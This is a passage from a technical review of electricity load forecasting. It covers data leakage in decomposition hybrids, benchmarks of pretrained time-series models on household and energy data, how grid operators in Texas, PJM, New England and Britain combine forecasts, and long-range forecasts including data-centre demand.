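Splitting performed poorly in a leak-free test on wind power. Tawn and Browell (2022), in *A review of very short-term wind and solar power forecasting*, split each window of data separately with a version of EMD and forecast the output of ten Australian wind farms one to six hours ahead. The hybrid did significantly worse at every horizon than assuming no change from the latest output, with an MAE 37% higher at two hours ahead. A simple autoregression was the better of two candidate models for every component, and Tawn and Browell think decomposition is unlikely to be competitive unless different components need very different models. Load has stronger daily and weekly cycles than wind, so splitting may suit it better.

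### How common the problem is

Several reviews describe leakage through decomposition as the norm. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) write in *Decomposition-based wind power forecasting models and their boundary issue* that existing wind studies "usually utilize future data" when decomposing the series. *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024) also reports that most studies decompose the whole series before dividing it into training and test sets. Safari and colleagues say that most EMD-based work on load and renewable generation ignores the problem at the end of the record, and Niyogi cites 15 papers from various fields that decompose the whole record once.

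None of these works counts how many load forecasting papers use leaked future data, so the proportion is unknown. But the problem is common enough that a very low error from a decomposition hybrid means little unless the paper explains how it avoided leakage.

### Checking a published hybrid

The most important thing to check is when the series was decomposed. A safe paper reports repeating the decomposition for every forecast, in training as well as testing, using only earlier data. A flowchart that shows the series being decomposed before the components are divided into training and test sets is a clear warning of leakage. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, list this order of steps among the common forms of leakage.

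Many papers don't give enough detail to tell whether future data leaked into the forecasts. Tawn and Browell list seven wind papers in which it is unclear how, or whether, the researchers separated test data from training data, and at least four of those use decomposition. If the code is available, readers can test for a leak by replacing all load after a chosen hour in the test period with arbitrary numbers and running the program again. A forecast made at that hour should stay exactly the same.

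The load and weather data also need checking, because load figures that the grid operator later revised can make forecast errors look smaller, as recorded weather can. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), which examines British electricity market data, warns that tests rebuilt from archives can include newer or revised data that nobody had at the time.

A paper proposing a hybrid should compare it with the same model without decomposition, a strong single model and an equal-weight average of several models. *Decomposition-Based Hybrid Models for Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* (2021) compares 21 hybrids only with one another, and doesn't state whether it decomposed each series before dividing it into training and test data. VMD performed best, but if the study decomposed each full series at once, the ranking may partly reflect how much information about the future each method leaks.

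This is a wider problem in energy forecasting. Tawn and Browell cite a survey in which 8 of 42 solar papers compared their model only with variants of itself. Hewamalage and colleagues describe another unfair comparison, in which papers score every model by mean absolute error but train only their own model to minimise it.

Finally, a result from one place over a few weeks may not hold elsewhere. *Energy-Arena* (2026) counts more than 2,400 papers on forecasting electricity prices, load and renewable generation in 2025, so some hybrids will look good by chance. Results from several grids over at least a full year are more convincing, especially if the gain appears in most of them. A gain of a few percent is consistent with the leak-free tests on load, but a claim that decomposition halved the error is a good reason to check for leaked future data.

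## Household meters and pretrained models

Most of the tests above forecast the load of a region or a whole country. Forecasts for single homes are also useful, for example to schedule a home battery or to judge how close a local transformer will come to its limit. Their errors are much larger, though. Pretrained models have recently forecast household demand about as well as any other method, without being fitted to local data. If one general model is already this accurate, combining it with others may add nothing. In a 2026 benchmark on Iraqi homes, a combination was slightly less accurate than the best pretrained model one day ahead, equally accurate over a week and slightly more accurate over 30 days.

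### Why one home is harder to forecast than a city

Suppose each home draws 1 kW on average, with unpredictable variation that has a standard deviation of 1 kW and is independent of other homes'. The total load of $N$ homes then averages $N$ kW, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt N$ kW. That standard deviation is 100% of the average load for one home, 14% for 50 homes and 1% for 10,000. Variation that homes share, such as the effect of a cold evening, doesn't cancel out, but a forecaster can predict much of it from the weather and the calendar.

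Real data follow a similar pattern. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (Haben, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that the relative error often falls as a power of the size of the local network. In data from an Irish trial of smart meters, the combined load of more than 100 homes was fairly smooth, but the load became more irregular as the groups got smaller. A low-voltage feeder supplies about 50 homes on average.

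Forecast error is also harder to measure for single homes. Suppose a home draws 0.5 kW all evening except for a 3 kW peak in the half-hour from 18:00. A forecast that puts the same peak at 18:30 is 2.5 kW too low in one half-hour and 2.5 kW too high in the next. A flat forecast of 0.5 kW makes only the first of these errors, so its MAE is half as large, although it predicts no peak. Haben and colleagues call counting a mistimed peak as two errors the double penalty.

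Averaging forecasts that disagree about the time of a peak can reduce the error but flatten the peak. If one forecast puts the peak at 17:30 and another at 18:30, their average has an RMSE 13% lower than either forecast's, but it never exceeds 1.75 kW. The average is therefore worse for someone who needs to know the height of the peak. Forecasts of daily totals avoid this problem.

### Earlier findings on averaging

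Haben and colleagues reviewed 221 papers on local demand, most of which consider only individual models. The few that combine models mostly report gains. Grmanová and colleagues averaged several statistical and machine-learning models, and the average was significantly more accurate than any of them. Using data from 32,000 customers, Mirowski and colleagues found that the mean of the best models could improve on the individual forecasts. That gain may be overstated if they used the test data to choose the best models.

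The best single model can also depend on the number of homes. In a comparison by Humeau and colleagues, linear regression was the most accurate method for single homes, but support vector regression was better for groups of more than 32. However, *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (2026), which compared nine neural networks, found that the choice of model matters little for most types of household. The networks' accuracy differed meaningfully only at longer horizons and on more varied data.

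### How a pretrained model forecasts an unfamiliar series

During training, on both real and artificial series, developers adjust the network's weights until it forecasts the later part of each series well from the earlier part. The weights then stay fixed. A new series serves only as input, much as a question does for a language model. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe a typical design, which works in four steps:

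1. Rescale the history by its own mean and standard deviation, and compress extreme values.
2. Cut the rescaled history into patches of 32 time steps.
3. Pass the patches through layers that relate each one to earlier ones, so that a pattern from previous weeks can influence the forecast.
4. Produce several quantiles for each future step, and convert them back to the original units.

Suppose a home uses 20 kWh a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, and used 25 kWh yesterday. Yesterday's value is one standard deviation above the mean, which the compression turns into 0.88. If the network's median output for tomorrow is 0.39, the reverse conversion gives 22 kWh. A town with the same pattern at a thousand times the scale would produce the same inputs, and its forecast would be 22,000 kWh. This scaling lets a model apply what it has learned about levels, trends and weekly cycles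 from other series, even ones outside the energy sector. Some models, including t0 and Amazon's Chronos-2, also accept inputs such as temperature forecasts and holidays.

### The ESHED-38 benchmark

ESHED-38 is a public record of daily electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, from May 2020 to June 2025. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, Neupane (2026) used it to compare 24 forecasting configurations, including naive forecasts, statistical models fitted to each home, tree ensembles and neural networks trained on all the homes together, three pretrained models and two combinations.

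One combination has seven members: exponential smoothing, two tree ensembles (LightGBM and XGBoost), two neural networks (N-HiTS and TFT) and two pretrained models (Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5). The other has eight and also uses recorded weather. Neupane fixed the members before seeing any test results and averaged their quantiles with equal weights. Chronos-2 therefore makes up a seventh of the seven-member combination it is compared with.

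On 48 consecutive Sundays from June 2024, every configuration forecast the next 30 days for each home, making 54,720 forecasts per configuration. The table gives each method's MAE as a fraction of the MAE of a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the latest value for the same weekday. Each score is a geometric mean over the homes. The members' mean is calculated from the seven scores above it.

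| | One day ahead | Days 1–7 | Days 1–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.809 |
| N-HiTS | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| LightGBM | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| TFT | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.880 |
| Mean of these seven scores | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Combination of the seven | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
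| Combination of eight, with weather | 0.763 | 0.786 | 0.797 |

Chronos-2 beat the seven-member combination by 1.1% one day ahead but lost to it by 1.4% over 30 days. Both margins are small, but Chronos-2 also beat exponential smoothing by only about 2% one day ahead. The seasonal-naive forecast is easy to beat because these homes have only a weak weekly cycle.

ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, measured how much a weak benchmark can inflate a pretrained model's apparent gains. On eight hourly load series, Chronos-2's median improvement one day ahead was 39% over a forecast that repeated the previous week, but 23% over a simple rule chosen on earlier data. One of the candidate rules was a combination, a weighted mean of the previous day's and the previous week's load.

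### Homes and significance tests

Over days 1–7, the seven-member combination had a lower CRPS than Chronos-2 in only 39% of homes, but its average rank among the 24 configurations was better (3.55 against 3.74). This can happen if the combination usually ranks a place or two below Chronos-2, but Chronos-2 falls further behind in the homes where it does badly. That would fit the view that combining forecasts protects against poor results.

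Neupane compared the top-ranked configuration at each horizon with each of the others, again by CRPS:

- One day ahead, Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives, including both combinations.
- Over days 1–7, the seven-member combination ranked first, but not significantly ahead of Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 or the older pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.
- Over days 1–30, the eight-member combination ranked first, but not significantly ahead of the other combination, TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2.

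The significance tests treat the 38 homes as independent, although all of them went through the same winter. The one-day result might therefore be less certain than it appears from the tests, and data from a second year could change the ranking.

The combination also takes longer to run. Its seven members took 21 minutes in total, while Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds for all its forecasts. The difference hardly matters for 38 homes but could matter for millions of meters.

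### Why the order might change with the horizon

One day ahead, the best member's error was 3.3% below the members' mean error, and the averaged forecast's error was 2.2% below it. Over the first week, the two errors were equal. Over 30 days, the averaged forecast did better, with an error 3.0% below the mean, compared with 2.0% for the best member.

A plausible explanation is that tomorrow's use depends mostly on recent use, which Chronos-2 made the best use of, so adding weaker models mainly added error. Over a month, the models also have to forecast how a home's typical use will drift with the season. They do this differently, so more of their errors may cancel. The benchmark did not test this.

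Averaging reduced error only slightly at any horizon because the models in the average made similar errors. If the seven models were equally accurate and MAE fell in the same proportion as RMSE, a 2% to 3% reduction in error would imply an error correlation of about 0.93 to 0.95. The leading models all forecast a nearly flat line at the home's recent level, and none could predict a visitor or a weekend away.

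They also all missed the start of the heating season, so averaging them could not help. The average scaled error for the following week rose from 0.49 for forecasts made on 24 November 2024 to 1.17 for those made a week later.

The recorded weather is probably wrong. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value is identical to those on two or more other dates. These dates form three year-long blocks, possibly because someone filled gaps by copying one year's sequence. The last block covers almost the whole test period. Every individual model that Neupane ran both with and without weather was less accurate with it over days 1–7. Weather information is therefore unlikely to explain the eight-member combination's narrow lead over 30 days.

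The benchmark covers one city, and it may understate what a better choice of members could achieve. TFT received the same weight as the best member, even though its error over 30 days was 9% higher. Even so, the combination protected against choosing a poor model, since TFT alone had an error 10% higher than the combination's.

### Pretrained and trained models on other energy data

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of energy data. It compares pretrained models with random forests and XGBoost models tuned and trained on each series' own history, using forecasts of 54 series one to three days ahead. The table gives the median RMSE as a fraction of the series' average size.

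| | Companies, regions and countries | Homes | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with weather and calendar | 0.038 | 0.791 | 0.762 |
| Chronos-2, past values only | 0.041 | 0.785 | 0.761 |
| FlowState, another pretrained model | 0.050 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | 0.052 | 0.783 | 0.892 |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | 0.063 | 0.985 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 0.108 | 1.00 | 0.907 |

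For companies, regions and countries, Chronos-2's error was about a quarter lower than that of the better XGBoost version. For homes, the two performed equally well, but the choice of XGBoost version mattered much more. One version forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast as an input to the next, so its errors can build up. If Chronos-2 had been compared only with this version, it would have appeared to improve household load forecasts by 20%.

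A general model can also be less accurate than specialised ones where local knowledge matters. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) tested Chronos-2 on French national load, with the same calendar information as the other models. Chronos-2 was significantly less accurate than all of them, including an additive model with fixed coefficients. Its largest errors came on public holidays and in cold spells. These results may differ from those in FETS because FETS used automatically tuned tree ensembles, while the French additive models build on years of work on that series.

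These weaknesses suggest that a pretrained model and a local additive model could complement each other, but the French comparison does not show that averaging their forecasts would beat the additive model alone.

### Combining pretrained models with one another

None of the 24 configurations on ESHED-38 combined only pretrained models, and Obermeier and colleagues report no combinations. By a rough estimate from the published scores, an average of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 would have beaten Chronos-2 alone one day ahead if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.98. Also by this estimate, the average would have matched the seven-member combination over 30 days if the correlation was about 0.95. Removing the combination's weaker members might therefore have been enough to reverse the one-day result.

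However, pretrained models may make very similar errors, because many are trained on the same public collections of time series. Combining models from different developers with different designs looks more promising than combining two versions of Chronos. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, for example, have different architectures but had almost the same median error across all the energy data in FETS, and Chronos-2 was more accurate in 57% of direct comparisons.

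The best pretrained model also varies across general datasets. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) found that a version of Chronos-Bolt was best on 20 of 30 datasets and a version of Moirai on the other 10. *REATS* (2026) uses a language model to decide how to combine forecasts. When it combined pretrained models, its mean squared error was 7.8% lower than that of the best conventional combination. A plain average of small models with very unequal accuracy was less accurate than the best single model. Neither study focuses on energy demand.

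A pretrained model can also be part of a hybrid. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) describes a method called Future-Boosting, in which a pretrained model forecasts future values of explanatory variables and a regression uses those forecasts to predict the price. In the reported tests, this method beat conventional regressions and pretrained models used alone.

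### When the test series was in the training data

Careful handling of the test data can't prevent one form of leakage in pretrained models. If the developers trained the model on a public series that a researcher later uses for testing, the model may have learned the outcomes.

Hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria is a clear example. A guide for the forecasting library skforecast tests pretrained models on the last two months of 2014. Meyer and colleagues point out that a common training collection, GIFT-Eval, contains that series twice. They repeated the test for the same season of 2024, using data newer than any real series in the collection. Here are the MAEs for day-ahead forecasts based on about three weeks of history, in MW and relative to a forecast that repeats the previous day:

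| | 2014 | 2024 | 2014, relative | 2024, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day | 331 | 615 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TS-ICL | 140 | 358 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| t0-alpha | 144 | 380 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Chronos-2, small version | 160 | 369 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188 | 477 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Moirai-2.0, small version | 197 | 457 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The models' errors were 2 to 2.6 times as large in 2024. Much of that increase reflects a harder period, since the naive forecast's error also rose, by 86%. But the models' errors also rose relative to the naive forecast's, which is consistent with leakage. This doesn't prove leakage, because demand in 2024 may have been harder for these models to predict in ways that the naive forecast's error doesn't measure.

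The risk that the test data overlaps with the training data varies between the other tests. ChandraMohan used the 2014 Victorian series and Portuguese meter data, and could not rule it out. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets among the training sources that developers have disclosed. On the datasets least likely to have leaked, Chronos-2's median error was still lower than XGBoost's, at 0.38 against 0.46. Neupane considers Iraqi household meter data almost certainly absent from the training data.

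Leakage can also distort a test of combining. A model that has memorised the test series looks too accurate, so averaging it with models that have not seen the series appears to reduce accuracy. Weights estimated on that series would favour the same model and then perform worse on new demand. The safest test of a pretrained model, or of a combination that includes one, uses demand recorded after the developers released the model.

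## Grid operators' practice and forecasts years ahead

Grid operators forecast demand that nobody has seen yet, every day, so their records avoid the leakage that spoils many back-tests. Several of them run more than one load model. But most control-room and market software needs a single load forecast as input, as Monforte points out in *Toward an Optimal Combined Load Forecast for System Operations* (2020), so someone has to turn several forecasts into one. Four operators do this in different ways:

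| Operator | What it averages | Who settles the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Six load forecasts, to make one more candidate | Operators choose a candidate |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and Midwest) | Three weather forecasts, and load models in two blends | Dispatchers choose a model and adjust it |
| ISO New England | Three weather forecasts, and all its load models | A forecaster sets the weights and adjusts the result |
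| NESO (Great Britain) | Historically nothing for demand | In-house team, with outside forecasts for reference only |

### Texas

ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, forecasts demand for each of the next 168 hours and updates the forecast hourly. Woodfin and Billo (2024), in *Board Education*, describe six basic forecasts. Four of them, labelled E, E1, E2 and E3, come from one model run on different weather forecasts. The other two come from the energy management system, the software used in the control room. Another forecast, M, is the average of the six.

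Four of M's six members are copies of one model and share its faults, so M is less diverse than a combination of six separate models. Some members also tend to err in the same direction. E2 uses the most extreme weather forecast for each zone for the next day, and E3 does the same for four or more days ahead. In 2021 the other two members were older models, A3 and A6, which *MTLF Performance* (Opheim, 2021) describes as prone to forecasting far too much load on very hot and very cold days. Suppose the four copies forecast 74, 75, 78 and 76 GW for a hot afternoon and the older models forecast 80 and 81 GW, which makes M 77.3 GW. If load turns out to be 75 GW, only one of the six forecasts was too low, so few errors cancel.

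Opheim nevertheless reports that M had historically been the best day-ahead forecast, but gives no error figures for it.

ERCOT's operators decide which forecast is active. *Load Forecasting Overview* (Opheim, 2019) reports that the day-ahead MAPE of the active forecast fell from 2.9% in 2015 to 2.4% in 2018, and that ERCOT's five in-house forecasts were active more than 90% of the time. The five appear to include the average (M), so the 90% figure doesn't show how often operators chose it. ERCOT also increased its weather stations from 20 to 46 in those years, which may explain much of the improvement.

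The active forecast isn't always meant to be the most accurate one. In August and the first half of September 2021, ERCOT's day-ahead forecast of the daily peak was too high on 35 of 46 days. Woodfin and Billo explain that posted forecasts generally leave out the cuts in demand that customers make when prices are high, so that a possible shortage stays visible. If customers then make those cuts, the forecast looks too high.

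Power companies that trade on these forecasts wanted to know how ERCOT chose among them. In 2019 a trade group proposed that ERCOT select the model best suited to the expected weather, explain each choice, and stop using A3 and A6. A later ERCOT summary of the proposal includes the first two parts but not the third.

### PJM and New England

PJM runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. In *Load Forecasting Overview*, Anastasio (2018) lists eight load models: four neural networks, two methods that look for similar past days, and two blends. The first blend averages three of the other models, with the most weight on the best. The second averages the first blend with three more models. Anastasio states that the blends "perform the best on average", again without giving figures.

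PJM's operators still don't use a blend every day. They often turn to specialised networks when the weather changes sharply, and to a similar-day method on holidays. That can be the right choice even if blends are more accurate on average, but it's hard to verify because a year has few major holidays. Slides from PJM (2023) show that dispatchers adjust the forecast throughout their shifts.

PJM also averages the forecasts of three weather vendors and adjusts their weights according to performance. This could matter more than the choice of load model. On the hottest days, PJM's load changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, so a temperature forecast that is half a degree more accurate reduces the load forecast error by about 1,300 MW.

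ISO New England comes closest to the combinations tested in research, except that a person sets the weights. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. Run neural networks that learn at different speeds, other statistical models and a similar-day forecast.
2. Check whether the results agree, and how accurate each model was over the past seven days.
3. Start from the software's default weights, then raise the weight of models that are doing well in steady conditions and lower that of models that are doing badly.
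4. Compare the result with the previous day's forecast, and adjust it by hand if necessary.

The forecaster does this by 5:30 and again by 9:30, and a colleague reviews the work. The forecaster updates the forecast if actual load later differs from it by more than 400 MW and the gap seems likely to last.

Seven days is a very short record for setting weights, but a forecaster who stays near the default weights limits the damage. The instruction to treat a model's disagreement with the others as a sign of inaccuracy is riskier, because that model may be the only one that reflects a change.

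ISO New England blends four forecasts of rooftop solar output. Knowland (2023), in *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting*, says that forecasters are more confident when the four converge and see more risk when they diverge.

*Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) describes a newer prototype method for quantifying that risk, which combines two sets of quantiles. For the first, ISO New England runs three load models on 30 weather scenarios at each of five probability levels. For the second, it adds the errors of past load forecasts on similar days to the current forecast. Each set's weight is proportional to the square of its width. If the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile is 1,000 MW wide in one set and 500 MW in the other, the weights are 80% and 20%.

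This rule favours the more cautious forecast. It helps because the first method's ranges narrow, and often miss the actual load, when errors come from the load models instead of the weather. Over about three months, day-ahead load was below the 10% quantile 11.1% of the time and below the 90% quantile 90.8% of the time, so the range between them contained 79.7% of outcomes, close to the intended 80%. But winter forecasts were too low, and good coverage over three months can hide ranges that are too wide in some weeks and too narrow in others.

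### Britain

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has relied on its own demand forecasts and a single weather supplier. Its draft *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) calls this unusual among grid operators and describes the single weather forecast as a "critical and single source of error". NESO used outside energy forecasts only for reference. It now plans to combine several weather forecasts and to run old and new methods side by side for a time to measure the improvement.

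British researchers had considered combining forecasts much earlier. NESO's *Balancing Programme Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) describes an older tool that forecasts demand at a few characteristic points of the day, called cardinal points, and fills in the half-hours between them using the profile of a similar past day. Taylor and Majithia (2000) addressed this second step in *Using combined forecasts with changing weights for electricity demand profiling*.

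Changing the weights over the day could help when one past day resembles tomorrow's morning and another resembles tomorrow's evening. Suppose the forecast based on the first day is 34 GW at 8:00 and 41 GW at 18:00, and the forecast based on the second is 36 and 39 GW. Equal weights give 35 and 40 GW. If the weight on the first day falls from 90% in the morning to 10% in the evening, the combined forecasts are 34.2 and 39.2 GW, each close to the forecast from the more relevant day. However, this method requires estimating more weights.

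NESO mentions a similar daily profile when describing the older tool, but doesn't mention weights. Its newer model is a neural network that forecasts a range of demand for the next 48 hours and updates the forecast every half-hour.

### Does the operator's choice beat the average?

No one appears to have published a comparison of the forecast an operator used with a plain average of its models, which would show whether human selection improves the forecast. PJM says its dispatchers' experience does, and ERCOT and PJM both rate their averages highly, but neither operator supports these statements with error figures for both the forecast it used and the plain average.

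PJM's forecasts had an error of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025 and overestimated load in the winter storm of late January 2026, according to RTO Insider. Both results reflect PJM's models and its dispatchers' changes together, so they don't show how accurate the models were on their own.

Texas is the best place for a proper test, because ERCOT publishes the hourly forecasts of all its models and marks the one in use. A researcher could take the forecasts available at a fixed time each day and compare the active one with M, with an equal-weight average and with the model that did best in earlier months. The test should treat days with large customer cuts separately. It could also use ERCOT's backcasts, made by rerunning the models with recorded weather, to separate the models' errors from those of the weather forecasts.

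### Ten years ahead, there are almost no past errors to learn from

Grid operators use other models to plan new power stations and transmission lines. ISO New England (2019) describes its ten-year forecast as "entirely different" from the one its control room uses. Forecasters can measure the error of their day-ahead forecasts every day, but planners must wait ten years to measure the error of a ten-year forecast.

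ISO New England's *Forecast Modeling Procedure for the 2019 CELT* fitted energy models to 27 years of data, from 1992 to 2018. Suppose a planner wanted to weight five such models by their accuracy ten years ahead, and each model needed at least 12 years of data. The first forecast would use data up to 2003 to predict 2013, and the last would use data up to 2008 to predict 2018, giving six errors per model. These errors aren't independent, because neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten years. A recession in 2008 would affect all six. No method can usefully estimate five weights from so little data, so the planner would have to use equal weights or rely on judgement about the models.

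The same shortage limits research. A study that combines annual models for one country can have 30 years of data but only two or three separate ten-year periods for testing forecasts. Pooling countries adds observations, but they aren't fully independent because countries share recessions and fuel-price shocks.

Weights based on past accuracy may also favour the wrong model. Efficiency and rooftop solar have pushed New England's consumption down since 2005, so weights based on the past 20 years would favour models that forecast flat or falling demand. ISO New England's *ISO-NE innovations push electricity forecast further into the future* forecasts a 44% rise, from 117,262 GWh in 2025 to 168,789 GWh in 2045, mainly because of electric heating and vehicles. Models that forecast flat or falling demand may do well again, but their past accuracy is little evidence of whether households will buy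 heat pumps.

### Shared assumptions

Long-range models often take their most important inputs from outside sources, and errors in those inputs can carry into the demand forecast. In a 2013 review, reproduced in Opheim's 2019 presentation, ERCOT attributed its forecast errors to overly optimistic forecasts of economic recovery and a changing link between the economy and energy use. It responded by basing growth on the number of homes and businesses connected to the grid instead of on economic variables.

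After that change, the forecast still depended on economic assumptions, but indirectly. By 2025, ERCOT (2025) was forecasting the number of connections from employment, housing and population, using projections from the consultancy Moody's. PJM's latest forecast also uses Moody's projections (Mooney, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026), as New England's did in 2019. If load models share an employment forecast that is too optimistic, averaging them won't correct the error.

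Running more scenarios helps capture uncertainty only in the inputs that the scenarios vary. PJM runs 403 weather scenarios based on the years 1994 to 2024. They show how far a hot summer could raise peak demand, but not how an error in the economic forecast would affect it.

Policy assumptions can change a forecast just as much. In 2024, ISO New England expected annual energy use to grow by 17% by 2033. A year later it expected 11% by 2034, and in 2026 about 9% by 2035. Developments Today attributes the latest cut to more conservative assumptions about electric vehicles and heat pumps after changes in government policy. The errors in these forecasts can't be measured yet because the outcomes aren't known. Averaging the three forecasts would give about 12%, but two of them use assumptions the operator has since abandoned.

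### Data centres

Demand from data centres is now the clearest case of forecasts that differ mainly in their assumptions. PJM expects its summer peak to reach about 222 GW by 2036, up 65.7 GW in ten years, as PA Environment Daily reported in January 2026, citing Utility Dive. ISO New England expects only a little growth from data centres and other large loads in the coming decade, according to its *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026).

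ERCOT's April 2026 forecast for Texas is the most extreme, reaching 367 GW by 2032, more than four times the record peak of 85.5 GW. Thornton, writing for a site that sells electricity plans, reports that ERCOT's chief executive expected less growth than this.

Forecasts for one region can also change a lot within a year. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) is 4.6 GW lower for 2029 than the previous year's version, but 18.6 GW higher for 2040.

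A long-term demand forecast depends heavily on which proposed projects the forecaster counts. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast Mid-Year Update* (July 2024) added loads with contracts and loads backed only by a letter from an officer of the local utility. The consultancy Modo Energy keeps ERCOT's forecast of ordinary demand but replaces those additions with its own estimate of large loads. Averaging the two forecasts would therefore change only the estimate of large loads, and any error in ERCOT's forecast of ordinary demand would remain in full.

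Suppose three forecasters estimate data-centre demand in one region in 2032. The first counts only projects with signed contracts and gets 10 GW. The second adds projects that have secured land and gets 30 GW. The third counts every request and gets 80 GW. Their average is 40 GW, which has a precise meaning:

| Projects | Size (GW) | Forecasts that include them | Counted in the average (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
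| With contracts | 10 | 3 of 3 | 10.0 |
| With land but no contract | 20 | 2 of 3 | 13.3 |
| All other requests | 50 | 1 of 3 | 16.7 |
| Total | 80 | | 40.0 |

The average amounts to assuming that customers will build two-thirds of the second group and one-third of the third. Those shares come from the number of forecasters who included each group, not from any estimate of what customers will build. If a fourth forecaster also counted every request, the average would rise to 50 GW.

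Such an average still gives some protection against relying on the worst of the three forecasts, but it isn't the most likely outcome, and three forecasts aren't enough to assign it a probability. Demand could be near 80 GW if the investment boom continues and near 10 GW if it ends. A planner deciding on a transmission line needs to see both cases, along with the cost of building too much or too little.

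Better evidence about which projects go ahead would improve the forecast more than another average. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM already checks utilities' requests for double counting and for how likely the demand is to materialize. In February, PJM (2026) proposed counting a load as firm only if the customer has a service or construction agreement and has made a verifiable financial commitment. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), published in May, compares the large loads in its forecasts with operational data. After several years of such comparisons, planners could replace the arbitrary fractions in the table with the observed share of promised demand that arrives.
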